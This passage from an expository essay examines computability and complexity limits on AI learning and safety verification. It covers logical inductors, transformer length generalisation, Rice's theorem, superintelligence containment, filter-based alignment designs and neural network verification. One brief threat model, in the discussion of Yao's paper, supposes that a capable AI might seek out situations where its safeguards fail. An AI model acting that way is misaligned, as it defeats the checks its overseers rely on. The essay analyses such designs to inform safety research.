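As the last row shows, planning in a single known environment is computable, so the difficulty comes from AIXI's enormous class of possible environments. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to be of any use to practical research. That seems a sensible but very low minimum, because a limit-computable agent may act badly for longer than any computable bound, and nobody watching it could tell when it had stopped doing so.

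### Prices for mathematical claims

Solomonoff's predictor represents uncertainty about data. People are also uncertain about calculations they haven't finished, such as whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it requires every logical consequence of a certainty to have probability 1. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the definition of π, so its probability must be 1 even before anyone has calculated it.

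*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method for assigning such probabilities and improving them over time. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A logical inductor is a sequence of daily prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if a program can compute each day's trades in polynomial time, and it exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

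To set each day's prices, their algorithm takes more traders from a list of all the efficient ones, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which this trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The large trader's total gains therefore stay below $1. If any of its members could make unlimited profits, the large trader would too, so none of them can.

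Many good properties follow from this one condition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) sketches why every price converges, because otherwise a price would keep swinging between two levels and a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices form a consistent set of probabilities, in which provable sentences have probability 1 and sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can check individual cases. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the sum of the prices of the three outcomes approaches 1 for later and later inputs, however slowly the program runs. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 as n grows.

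All these guarantees are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can set every price on day 23 to zero and still have a logical inductor, so the definition doesn't restrict the prices on any particular day. They also prove that no computable function can bound how long we have to wait. Suppose such a function gave, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. We could then test any sentence by running two searches side by side:

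1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Look for a margin and a day past the promised one on which the price is still too low.

If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to a value below $1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide provability, which is impossible for any consistent theory that can describe computations.

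Unlike AIXI, this algorithm can run, and we can read its prices each day, but no algorithm can compute how much to trust them. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method impractical.

### Learners that exist but can't be computed

Ordinary learning theory sets a more modest goal than Solomonoff's. A learner must use a random sample to do nearly as well as the best option in some fixed class, with high probability. Even for this goal, it can be surprisingly hard to determine whether a learner exists.

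In *Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (2019), Shai Ben-David and colleagues studied a task in which the examples are real numbers between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown distribution that uses only finitely many numbers. The learner has to name a finite set that contains most of the probability. If the examples were whole numbers, the learner could return every number up to the largest in the sample, and with a big enough sample it would probably miss very little. Real numbers can't be listed in this way, and whether a learner exists for them depends on how many there are, which the standard axioms of set theory leave open. If the continuum hypothesis is true, meaning that no size of infinity lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers, a learner exists. The axioms also allow there to be so many real numbers that no learner exists.

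"Undecidable" here describes a single statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, not a family of questions as in the halting problem. The result also has little bearing on computers, because its definition of a learner includes any mathematical function from samples to sets, whether or not a program can compute it. And a computer that stores numbers with a fixed number of digits could return every number it can store.

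Sushant Agarwal and colleagues (2020) responded in *On Learnability with Computable Learners* by requiring both the learner and the rules it produces to be programs. This removes the dependence on exotic functions, but some classes that were learnable no longer are. One example is the class that contains, for each program n that halts, the function that gives 1 for the number n and 0 for every other number. Suppose every training example is the number n with the label 1. If program n halts, the learner has to return the function that gives 1 for n. If it doesn't halt, the class contains no such function, so the learner has to return a different one. This learner could therefore be used to solve the halting problem. The difficulty disappears in this example if the learner may return functions from outside the class, which most engineers would allow.

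Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved a result about neural networks in *The Difficulty of Computing Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*. They considered problems such as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements. For some of these, accurate networks exist but no training algorithm can find them, even if it may make random choices. For any K above 2, they construct cases in which:

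- no algorithm finds a network accurate to K digits with a probability above one half;
- some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but the number of training examples it needs has no limit;
- some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits with few examples.

Some learning goals are uncomputable because an algorithm can read only finitely many digits of a real number, while the right answer may jump when that number changes very slightly. For example, suppose the goal is to minimize |x| + |y| subject to x + ay = 1. The best choice is x = 1 and y = 0 if a is slightly below 1, but x = 0 and y = 1/a if a is slightly above 1. Now suppose that a is exactly 1 and the algorithm reads its digits one by one. When it stops to answer, the digits it has read are still consistent with values on both sides of 1, and no answer is close to the right one for both.

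Real training data are finite lists of digits, so a program can treat them as exact and solve the problem they describe. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee that this solution is close to the solution for the quantities that the data approximate. Colbrook and colleagues also identify conditions under which an algorithm can find accurate and stable networks. Their result is therefore a reason to check whether those conditions hold, but it doesn't show that neural networks are unreliable in general.

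### How long the training examples must be

A more pressing question for language models is whether training on short texts leads to correct behaviour on longer ones. Researchers call this length generalisation, and trained transformers achieve it on some tasks but not others. Theorists have asked what could guarantee it.

In 1967 Gold described a learner that always succeeds in the limit. It goes through a list of all candidate programs and returns the first one that matches every example so far. If each program gives a yes-or-no answer for every string, and the learner sees all strings in order of length, then every wrong program listed before the first correct one eventually fails to match an example, and the learner settles on a correct program. As with the halting guesses, nothing indicates when this has happened.

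*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) examines whether a computable function can take the size of the correct program and give a length N, such that seeing the program's behaviour on all strings up to length N is enough to identify its behaviour on longer ones. For finite automata with c states, N = 2c − 2 is enough. For an automaton with ten states that reads 0s and 1s, this means all strings of up to 18 symbols, of which there are 524,287. For context-free grammars, a standard way of describing nested structures such as brackets, no computable function gives such an N.

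What separates the two cases is whether an algorithm can decide if two programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same answer for every string. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound exists exactly when it can. The argument is simple in both directions:

- Suppose we can compute N. To compare two programs, we run them on every string up to the length N for the larger one. If they agree on all of these, the examples can't tell them apart, so they must be equivalent.
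- Suppose we can decide equivalence. There are finitely many programs of a given size. For each pair that is not equivalent, we search for the shortest string on which they differ, and the search is sure to end. The longest of these strings gives us N.

### A transformer that solves equations

Chen and colleagues found length generalization bounds for some simple programs in C-RASP, a small programming language that models what transformers can do. A C-RASP program counts how many positions so far satisfy some condition, then compares the counts. To recognise correctly matched brackets nested at most four deep, it checks that the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones by 0 to 4 at every position, and that the totals are equal at the end. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) then showed that no computable bound exists for C-RASP as a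 whole. C-RASP corresponds exactly to transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, so the result also holds for those transformers, even with two layers.

Yang and colleagues' proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method that decides whether a given polynomial equation, such as x² + 3y = z³, has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Any polynomial equation can be broken up into small equations of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. Yang and colleagues represent the value of a variable by the number of times its letter occurs in a string, and write C-RASP programs that accept only strings whose counts satisfy these equations.

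Constants and sums are easy, since the program only has to compare counts. Multiplication needs a trick, because C-RASP can't multiply one count by another. With capitals as extra marker letters, the string for 3 · 2 = 6 is

xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

without the spaces. It has three x's, two y's and six z's. The program checks the order of the letters and two further conditions:

- At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's.
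- At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's are equal.

These force every block of z's to be as long as the block of x's, and there is one block of z's for each y. The number of z's is therefore the number of x's times the number of y's.

To handle a system of equations, the program reads a sequence of such strings, divided by separators, and checks that each variable has the same count throughout. It accepts some string if and only if the original equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide whether such a program accepts anything, so none can decide whether it is equivalent to a program that always rejects. By the theorem of Chen and colleagues, the training length therefore has no computable bound.

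Suppose a training set labels every string up to length N "reject". The simplest explanation is that every string should be rejected. But the labels may come from a program for an equation whose smallest solution is so large that the first string to accept is longer than N. The maximum length of that first string grows faster than any computable function of the program's size.

This seems to contradict the computable bound that Chen and colleagues had proved for some two-layer programs, but the results are consistent because those programs can't compare counts with a constant, as in "at most 4". They therefore can't recognise even the brackets nested four deep.

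### Whom the theorem binds

If two programs agree on every string up to length N, no learner can tell them apart from examples up to length N alone. This limit applies to gradient descent, to a human mathematician, and even to an imaginary machine that solves the halting problem, so a better training method can't remove it.

No program can compute a sufficient length for every program size. For any one size, though, the required length is a finite number, and a learner given that number could use it as advice, in the sense used for networks with real-number weights.

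The theorem also concerns an unusually strict task, in which the learner must be right about every string of every length, for every program of a given size, including programs that search for solutions to equations. Particular tasks can be far easier. For instance, deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s needs only a one-layer program, and Chen and colleagues prove that for such programs the required length grows at most with the square of the largest constant in the program. The learner also gets only labelled strings, and would need no examples if it were given the program itself.

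Finally, the proof requires attention that compares counts exactly, however long the string is. Real hardware also rounds inside attention. Yang and colleagues show that transformers with fixed precision throughout correspond to a smaller language, C-RASP₊, in which programs can count only up to a fixed threshold. Such transformers can't compare the numbers of 1s and 0s in strings of every length, but the required length has a computable upper bound that is exponential in the size of the program or transformer.

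This cannot be made much smaller, because of programs like "accept if there are exactly 1,000,000,000 a's". The constant takes only 30 binary digits to write, but on strings of fewer than a billion symbols the program gives the same answers as one that always rejects. Rounding therefore makes the task possible, but it is still infeasible in the worst case.

### Fewer examples, or longer ones

If the learner has to see every string up to an exponential length, it needs a doubly exponential number of examples. With two letters, there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, proved that most of these examples are unnecessary. Some long strings have short descriptions, such as "a, repeated 1,000,000,000 times". If two C-RASP₊ programs differ, they differ on some string whose description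 of this kind is only polynomially long, and the same holds for C-RASP programs that don't nest one count inside another. There are only exponentially many such descriptions, whereas the earlier bound required a doubly exponential number of strings. The result reduces the number of examples but not their length, which can still be exponential.

Zetzsche and colleagues use this bound to explain why transformers do badly in experiments on a task that C-RASP can express, when one might expect them to generalise on all such tasks. The task is to recognise strings with an even number of a's, where that number is at most 2k for some moderate k. A C-RASP program for it lists every permitted number (0, 2, 4 and so on), which takes 51 conditions when k is 50. Checking for more than 50 a's takes a single comparison with a six-digit binary number. The bound on the number of examples is therefore exponential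 in k for the even-number task and polynomial in k for the comparison. In training runs, the transformers generalised almost perfectly on the comparison and failed on the even-number task. This is suggestive, but the bound shows only how many examples are enough. Explaining the failure would take a proof that so many are necessary, and Zetzsche and colleagues acknowledge that they have only the upper bound.

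Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, relax the requirement that the learner be perfect. Their learner sees a random sample of strings and has to be right only on most random strings of any greater length. They imagine an automaton that reads a string and tracks whether the trained transformer and the correct one have disagreed yet. If the transformers have fixed precision and no information about positions, this automaton can never return to a state it has left, so it can change state only a limited number of times. The training strings have to be long enough for it to make all of those changes.

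This creates a trade-off between the length of the examples and the number required. With an alphabet of s letters, each random letter has at least a 1/s chance of moving the automaton out of any state it can still leave. Suppose s = 2 and C = 20. A random string of 20 letters may have only a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of completing all 20 moves, which multiplies the bound on the number of examples by about a million. With 40 letters, the chance is better than one half. Doubling the length of the examples therefore cuts the bound by a factor of about half a million. Lengthening them further hardly reduces it.

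Henry and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of task, such as detecting whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared, and tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed. More complex tasks needed more and longer examples, but the transformer's size made little difference. Their theory predicts the effect of task complexity but overestimates the effect of the transformer's size.

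These bounds describe how the requirements grow, but Henry and colleagues say they don't yet give realistic numbers. One of their two formulas for C contains the number of values the hardware can represent, raised to a power one greater than the length of the vectors in each attention unit. With 16-bit numbers and vectors of length 64, this term is about 10³¹³. Their other formula gives much smaller values for a two-letter alphabet, but it grows rapidly with the number of letters, and a language model's alphabet is its vocabulary of tokens. Henry and colleagues suggest that training with much less precise numbers might bring the bounds down to a useful size, though with 4-bit numbers the term in the first formula would still be about 10⁷⁸.

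## Proofs that AI behaviour cannot be checked in general

Training rarely guarantees how a system will behave on inputs that differ from its training examples, so developers might prefer to check the program after training. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that rules out the most general kind of checker. Several writers have since applied it to AI, and some conclude that nobody will ever be able to verify that an advanced AI system is safe.

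### Rice's theorem

No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever output a certain word, X, by reading its text. The reason is much the same as the reason no machine can test whether other machines ever print 0. Suppose a program C could do this. Given a program p and an input i, we could write a new program t that runs p on i, discards anything p outputs, and then outputs X. Since t outputs X exactly when p halts on i, C could solve the halting problem by reading the text of t, but no program can solve that problem.

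Rice's theorem extends this undecidability to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is about what programs compute if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Squares its input" meets both conditions. "Is under 100 lines long" fails the first, because a short program and a long one can compute the same function. A checker can decide that property by counting lines.

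To prove the theorem, take any such property and consider a program that runs for ever on every input. Suppose that this program lacks the property. Some other program, q, must have it. Given p and i, we now write t so that on any input y it does the following:

1. Run p on i, and discard anything p outputs.
2. Run q on y, and output the result.

If p halts on i, then t computes exactly what q computes, so t has the property. If p doesn't halt on i, t runs forever on every input, so t lacks the property. A checker for the property would again solve the halting problem. If the program that runs forever has the property, as it does for "never outputs X", we choose a q that lacks it, and the same argument works with the answers swapped.

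The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is right about every program, but it allows checkers that sometimes answer "don't know". For example, a checker could approve a program only if the program's text shows that every output first passes through a filter that deletes X. This checker would never approve a program that outputs X, but it would also fail to approve many harmless ones. The theorem also allows checkers that are usually right, such as a language model that predicts whether a program will stop.

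### Programs that cause harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best human minds. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether running program R on data D will harm people, and a controller that runs R only if doing so won't harm anyone. They describe a program that runs p on i and then carries out the instruction HarmHumans. This is our program t with harm in place of X, so no algorithm can compute Harm for every program.

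*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers want to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have likewise proved that a particular operating system does what its designers specified.

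This is correct, but Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated it. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program that its input describes, and that it has at least one operation, HarmHumans, that harms people. Whether this one machine does harm is then a separate question for each input, and no algorithm answers all of these questions. It is easy, however, to answer whether the machine does harm on at least one input. It does, because some input describes a program that calls HarmHumans.

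CSER also rejects the assumption, since engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This reply is less convincing now that many AI agents routinely write and run programs. A time limit is a better answer. If the software stops every program after a million steps, a controller can find out what a program would do by running it in isolation for a million steps. The controller would still need an accurate copy of the program's surroundings, which is a serious practical difficulty but is unrelated to the halting problem.

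Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods remain possible, but say that even the best would have a positive error rate. That is true only if wrongly blocking a program counts as an error. A controller that blocks every program it can't prove harmless allows no harmful runs. It fails their definition of containment, which also requires it to allow every harmless run.

They also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. But the same reasoning would imply that nobody could know that a pocket calculator adds. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. However, a system that is impossible to predict on some inputs can still be easy to predict on the inputs it actually receives.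 For example, a universal Turing machine is entirely predictable while it runs a three-line program that adds one.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an early version of the containment paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) make a more modest argument. They note that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that transmits missile launch codes, yet people use their phones because they are confident for practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but admit that computability theory can't settle the question.

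### Designs that always stop

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume that someone has written a judge, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every AI model, whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. They therefore recommend building systems from parts with proven properties and combining them in ways that preserve those properties.

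One design by Melo and colleagues is a filter. The judge checks each output, and the software replaces any that it rejects with a fixed output that it accepts. The system then never produces an output that the judge rejects, even if nobody understands the model inside it. This works as long as the model and the judge always finish. A single forward pass always finishes, but an agent that calls a model in a loop may not, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps.

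Guaranteed halting is not enough to make alignment and other properties decidable, despite claims that it is. For any program p, we can write a program t that, on input n, runs p for n steps, then outputs X if p has stopped and "OK" if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but it outputs X for some n exactly when p halts, so no algorithm can determine, for all such programs, whether they ever output X. A fixed limit on the number of steps does solve the problem, because a program that always stops within 1,000 steps can read at most 1,000 symbols of its input, which leaves a finite number of cases to check.

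In the published version of *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) also propose giving a system the objective R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it would do so only if the system actually pursues the objective. They began by asking whether a trained system pursues the objective it was given, and a counter outside the model doesn't depend on the answer.

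### The claim that machines can't be moral

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies the halting problem to machines that infer moral principles from data. In his example, civilians gather beside an enemy base while a military drone is heading for it. The drone must weigh its orders to destroy aircraft against its commitments to limit civilian casualties and respect international law. If its calculation never ends, it will strike by default, without having decided to. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision, and argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible. He concludes that the drone isn't a moral agent, because a moral agent must be guaranteed to reach a decision in every situation.

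The argument fails because the halting theorem rules out only a checker that works for all programs, while the drone runs one program, which engineers can design to finish. Passamonti also requires a moral agent to decide "within the required time constraints", and a deadline makes the checking problem decidable, as the time limit did for harmful programs. Engineers can also make the drone abort the mission if it hasn't decided by the deadline. Passamonti might reply that an automatic abort isn't a moral decision, but that objection doesn't depend on the halting problem.

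He also, oddly, directs the argument at machines that learn from data and leaves open whether it applies to those with explicitly programmed rules. But a neural network's forward pass takes a fixed number of steps, whereas a program that reasons from explicit rules may search forever for a proof that an action is permitted.

Passamonti contrasts the drone with a human operator, who he says would always reach a decision. He gives no evidence for this, and people do sometimes freeze. A person can also follow any program by hand, so no algorithm can determine, for every set of instructions, whether someone following them will ever finish. If this undecidability ruled out moral agency, people wouldn't be moral agents either.

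### All finite machines at once

Real computers are finite, so Rice's theorem seems not to apply to them. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to rule out this exception using Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the links that connect them.

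The proof turns each Turing machine into a sentence stating that the machine starts correctly, follows its table at every step and eventually halts. The objects in a structure represent moments of time and squares of tape. If the machine halts, its run uses finitely many moments and squares, so the sentence is true in some finite structure. If the machine never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that decides whether a sentence is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

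Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI system that rewrites itself could end up in any finite configuration, so a safety certificate would have to cover them all. He accepts that an exhaustive search can check any single fixed configuration. This concession matters more than he allows, because a system limited to 10³⁰ bits of memory has only finitely many configurations. The question is then decidable, though there are far too many configurations to search. Particular claims about structures of every size can also be provable despite Turing's theorem. For example, we can prove that the three-line machine correctly adds one to a binary number of any length.

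The paper also considers programs that modify themselves. Suppose a fixed rule turns each program into its successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some further conditions, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next modification will change its safety. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property "the modification leaves safety unchanged". Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

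A proof can cover every version of a system even if the function it computes keeps changing. Suppose a system learns new answers every day but always sends its outputs through the same filter, which deletes X. It computes a different function each day, yet a short proof shows that no version ever outputs X. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his theorem may not apply when engineers restrict the permitted modifications, but points out that this reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. The size of the reduction depends on the restriction, and the theorem doesn't measure it.

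He also argues that using another AI system as a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises and would need a supervisor of its own. But proof-carrying code, one of the methods he discusses, avoids this. The AI system must attach a proof of safety to each action, and a simple program checks the proof. This program can be far less capable than the system that found the proof. The drawback is that the system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long or too hard to find.

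The paper's result about testing matters more in practice. A tester who tries finitely many inputs can't rule out bad behaviour on the others without also knowing something about how the program works. This limit doesn't apply to a checker that reads the program's text.

### Finite but expensive

A deployed language model reads at most a fixed number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible inputs. If its random choices come from a known seed, we could in principle check its output for every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens, so nobody will ever check them all one by one. A practical checker has to use the network's structure to check many inputs at once.

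Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this for small networks of ReLU neurons in *Reluplex* (2017). These neurons, like those our clerk calculated by hand, output their total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. If we know which neurons output zero, the rest of the network is only multiplication and addition, and linear programming, a standard method, can quickly find out whether any input in that case breaks the specification. But each neuron may or may not output zero, so a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases.

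Katz and colleagues report that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. This means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but nobody knows a method that finds violations quickly in every case, and such a method would also solve a great many other hard problems. We can see where the difficulty comes from by building logical formulas out of neurons. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false:

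- "Not x" is 1 − x.
- "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1).
- ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so a specification can use it to exclude fractional inputs.

Because "or" can be built from "not" and "and", a network can calculate the value of any logical formula on each row of its truth table. Asking whether some permitted input makes the network output 1 is then the same as asking whether the formula is true on some row, which is an NP-complete problem. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proves that the problem remains as hard for networks with just one layer and simple specifications.

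Verifying a neural network is hard in the worst case, but Katz and colleagues developed a method that works on some networks of practical interest. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype system that warns unmanned aircraft about possible collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which can be on or off in up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their program considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when necessary, and for many neurons it never is. It proved, for instance, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could verify, but far smaller than a language model.

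*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves a related result about policies, rules that assign an action to each situation. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that acts safely on exactly the rows of its truth table where the formula is true, so the policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology. Verifying perfect safety is therefore coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for questions where a single counterexample proves the answer is "no".

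Yao shows that the problem is just as hard if we tolerate an error rate smaller than that of a single bad row in the truth table. For a formula with 30 simple statements, one bad row is an error rate of about one in a billion. Much looser standards are easy to test. A policy that fails in 1% of situations has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing 1,000 random tests. If it fails in one situation in a billion, we would need about three billion random tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Random tests also reveal little about how the policy would do against an attacker who searches for the bad row.

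Yao defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that a capable AI system might itself seek out rare situations in which its safeguards fail. But he confuses the worst situation with the worst policy. A safety guarantee should cover the worst situation that a given policy can meet, whereas the coNP-completeness result concerns the policies that are hardest to verify, and developers can choose one that is easier. His theorem is a good reason to design systems with verification in mind, but it gives little support to his conclusion that perfectly safe machine learning is logically impossible.

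Transformers are even harder to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies those with hard attention that selects a single position. It proves that determining whether two of them give the same answers on strings of every length is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory required can grow exponentially with their size. One reason is that a small transformer can be equivalent to a finite automaton that is doubly exponentially larger, so translating it into an automaton and checking that is impractical. Verification is undecidable for transformers that use softmax attention with unlimited precision. The paper describes substantial practical progress in verifying networks without attention, the subject of an annual competition, but says verifying transformers remains largely infeasible.

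### Writing down what "safe" means

All these checkers need an exact specification. For the collision networks, Katz and colleagues could write one as a few inequalities about distance, speed and the advice given. Alfonseca and colleagues assume an instruction called HarmHumans, and Melo and colleagues assume a judge, which they describe as the main practical difficulty of their filter. Such assumptions don't weaken an impossibility proof, since the point is that checking would be impossible even with a perfect definition, but someone who wants to certify a system has to supply the definition.

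In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values don't provide a specification to check AI behaviour against. People disagree about what they want, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of it, and their values change, partly because of AI systems. Even a narrow goal such as removing bias requires contested choices. Researchers who removed gender stereotypes from a language system deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", and no theorem determines which associations to remove.

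Some specifications would also have to mention facts that nobody knows. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless until a new disease appears that relies on similar binding, and then the same answer could help someone make a weapon. The program and its output haven't changed, so a checker that examines only these can't detect the new danger.

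Narrower specifications avoid much of this problem. A developer can list the actions an agent may take and use a filter to block everything else, without verifying the model. The list still has to be right, since an approved action, such as sending an email, can do harm in circumstances the developer didn't foresee.

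## Finite machines and the cost of computation

Checking a language model on every possible input would take far too long, but computability theory counts this as a solvable problem because there are finitely many inputs. For a machine of fixed size, the time and memory needed to compute an answer usually matter more than whether the answer is computable.

### Anything finite fits in a table

Every function with finitely many possible inputs is computable, because a program can store a table of each input with its value and look up the answer. This is true even when the inputs come from an undecidable problem, such as provability in first-order logic. Some program gives the right answer for every formula of up to a thousand keyboard characters, though nobody knows how to write that program.

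The Church–Turing thesis therefore rules out no finite set of answers, however hard they are to find. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies this point to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell them apart. He sets a generous limit of 10²⁰ bits on the conversation. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a particular person would say next. The table would be far too large for the observable universe, but it is finite, so even a finite automaton could pass the test, and uncomputability can't be what prevents computers from passing, if anything does.

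Penrose considered such tables in *Shadows of the Mind* and replied that a computer using one would be right only by chance, without any understanding. Aaronson objects that this abandons the original claim. Penrose had set out to identify a task that people can do and computers can't, but his reply is about what happens inside the computer.

Tables quickly become too large to build. A table for all inputs of 300 bits, enough for about 37 typed characters, needs 2³⁰⁰ entries, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 20 billion entries. But many functions don't need a table. For example, the three-line machine that adds one to a binary number takes at most 301 steps on any 300-bit input.

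### Waiting for a machine to repeat itself

The halting problem is decidable for machines with a fixed amount of memory. Consider a computer with one megabyte, or 8,000,000 bits, which hold its program and everything else that affects what it does. Suppose it is deterministic, so its present state fixes its next one, and closed, so it receives nothing from outside, not even the time from a clock. It then has 2^8,000,000 possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without halting, it must have repeated a state, and it will loop forever. We can therefore find out whether it halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state.

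This doesn't contradict Turing, whose machines have unlimited tape. Counting the steps takes only about one more megabyte of memory, but the wait is far too long. The number 2⁸'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ has about 2.4 million digits. At a billion steps per second, the wait in seconds has only nine fewer digits, and the wait in years has seven or eight fewer than that.

Many machines repeat themselves much sooner, but some do take about this long. A machine could use nearly all its memory as a counter, add one at each step and halt when the counter is full. Anyone who watched it for the age of the universe would see a number going up, with no sign that it would stop.

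### From computable to feasible

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory a problem requires grow with the length n of the input. Its main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n², and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. At a billion steps per second, the difference looks like this:

| Input length n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
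| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |
| 300 | 90 microseconds | 6 × 10⁷³ years |

Faster hardware barely helps with exponential growth. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can handle inputs about 32 times as long if the method takes n² steps on an n-bit input, but only about ten bits longer if it takes 2ⁿ steps.

Theorists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time. One reason is that details of the machine rarely affect the classification. Giving a Turing machine a second tape may save a lot of time, but it doesn't turn an exponential method into a polynomial one. Another is that an efficient program remains efficient if it calls another efficient program as a subroutine.

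P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine can decide in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a machine can check in polynomial time. Sudoku, generalised to grids of any size, is in NP because a completed grid is easy to check, even if finding it is hard. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

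A diagonal argument like the one for the halting problem won't by itself settle whether P equals NP. Such arguments still work if every machine can consult the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers some fixed kind of question. But P and NP are equal with some oracles and different with others, so an argument that works with every oracle can't settle the question.

Gödel applied this kind of question to Hilbert's decision problem in a 1956 letter to von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses. He asked how long it takes to determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. That problem is decidable, because a machine can try every string up to that length. But if the symbols are bits and n is 1,000, there are more than 10³⁰¹ strings. Gödel wrote that if a machine needed only about n² steps, it could replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice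 of axioms. He reasoned that n could be made so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no reason to keep thinking about the problem.

Aaronson concludes that the story of Hilbert's problem isn't over until someone settles whether P equals NP. This seems right, because although Church and Turing proved that no method works for proofs of unlimited length, a method that quickly found every proof short enough to read would have given Hilbert most of what he wanted.

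### Efficient simulation and quantum computers

The original thesis is about which functions people can calculate by rote and implies nothing about speed. The counter machines in Jiang and colleagues' proof, for instance, may take exponentially longer than a Turing machine to compute the same function.

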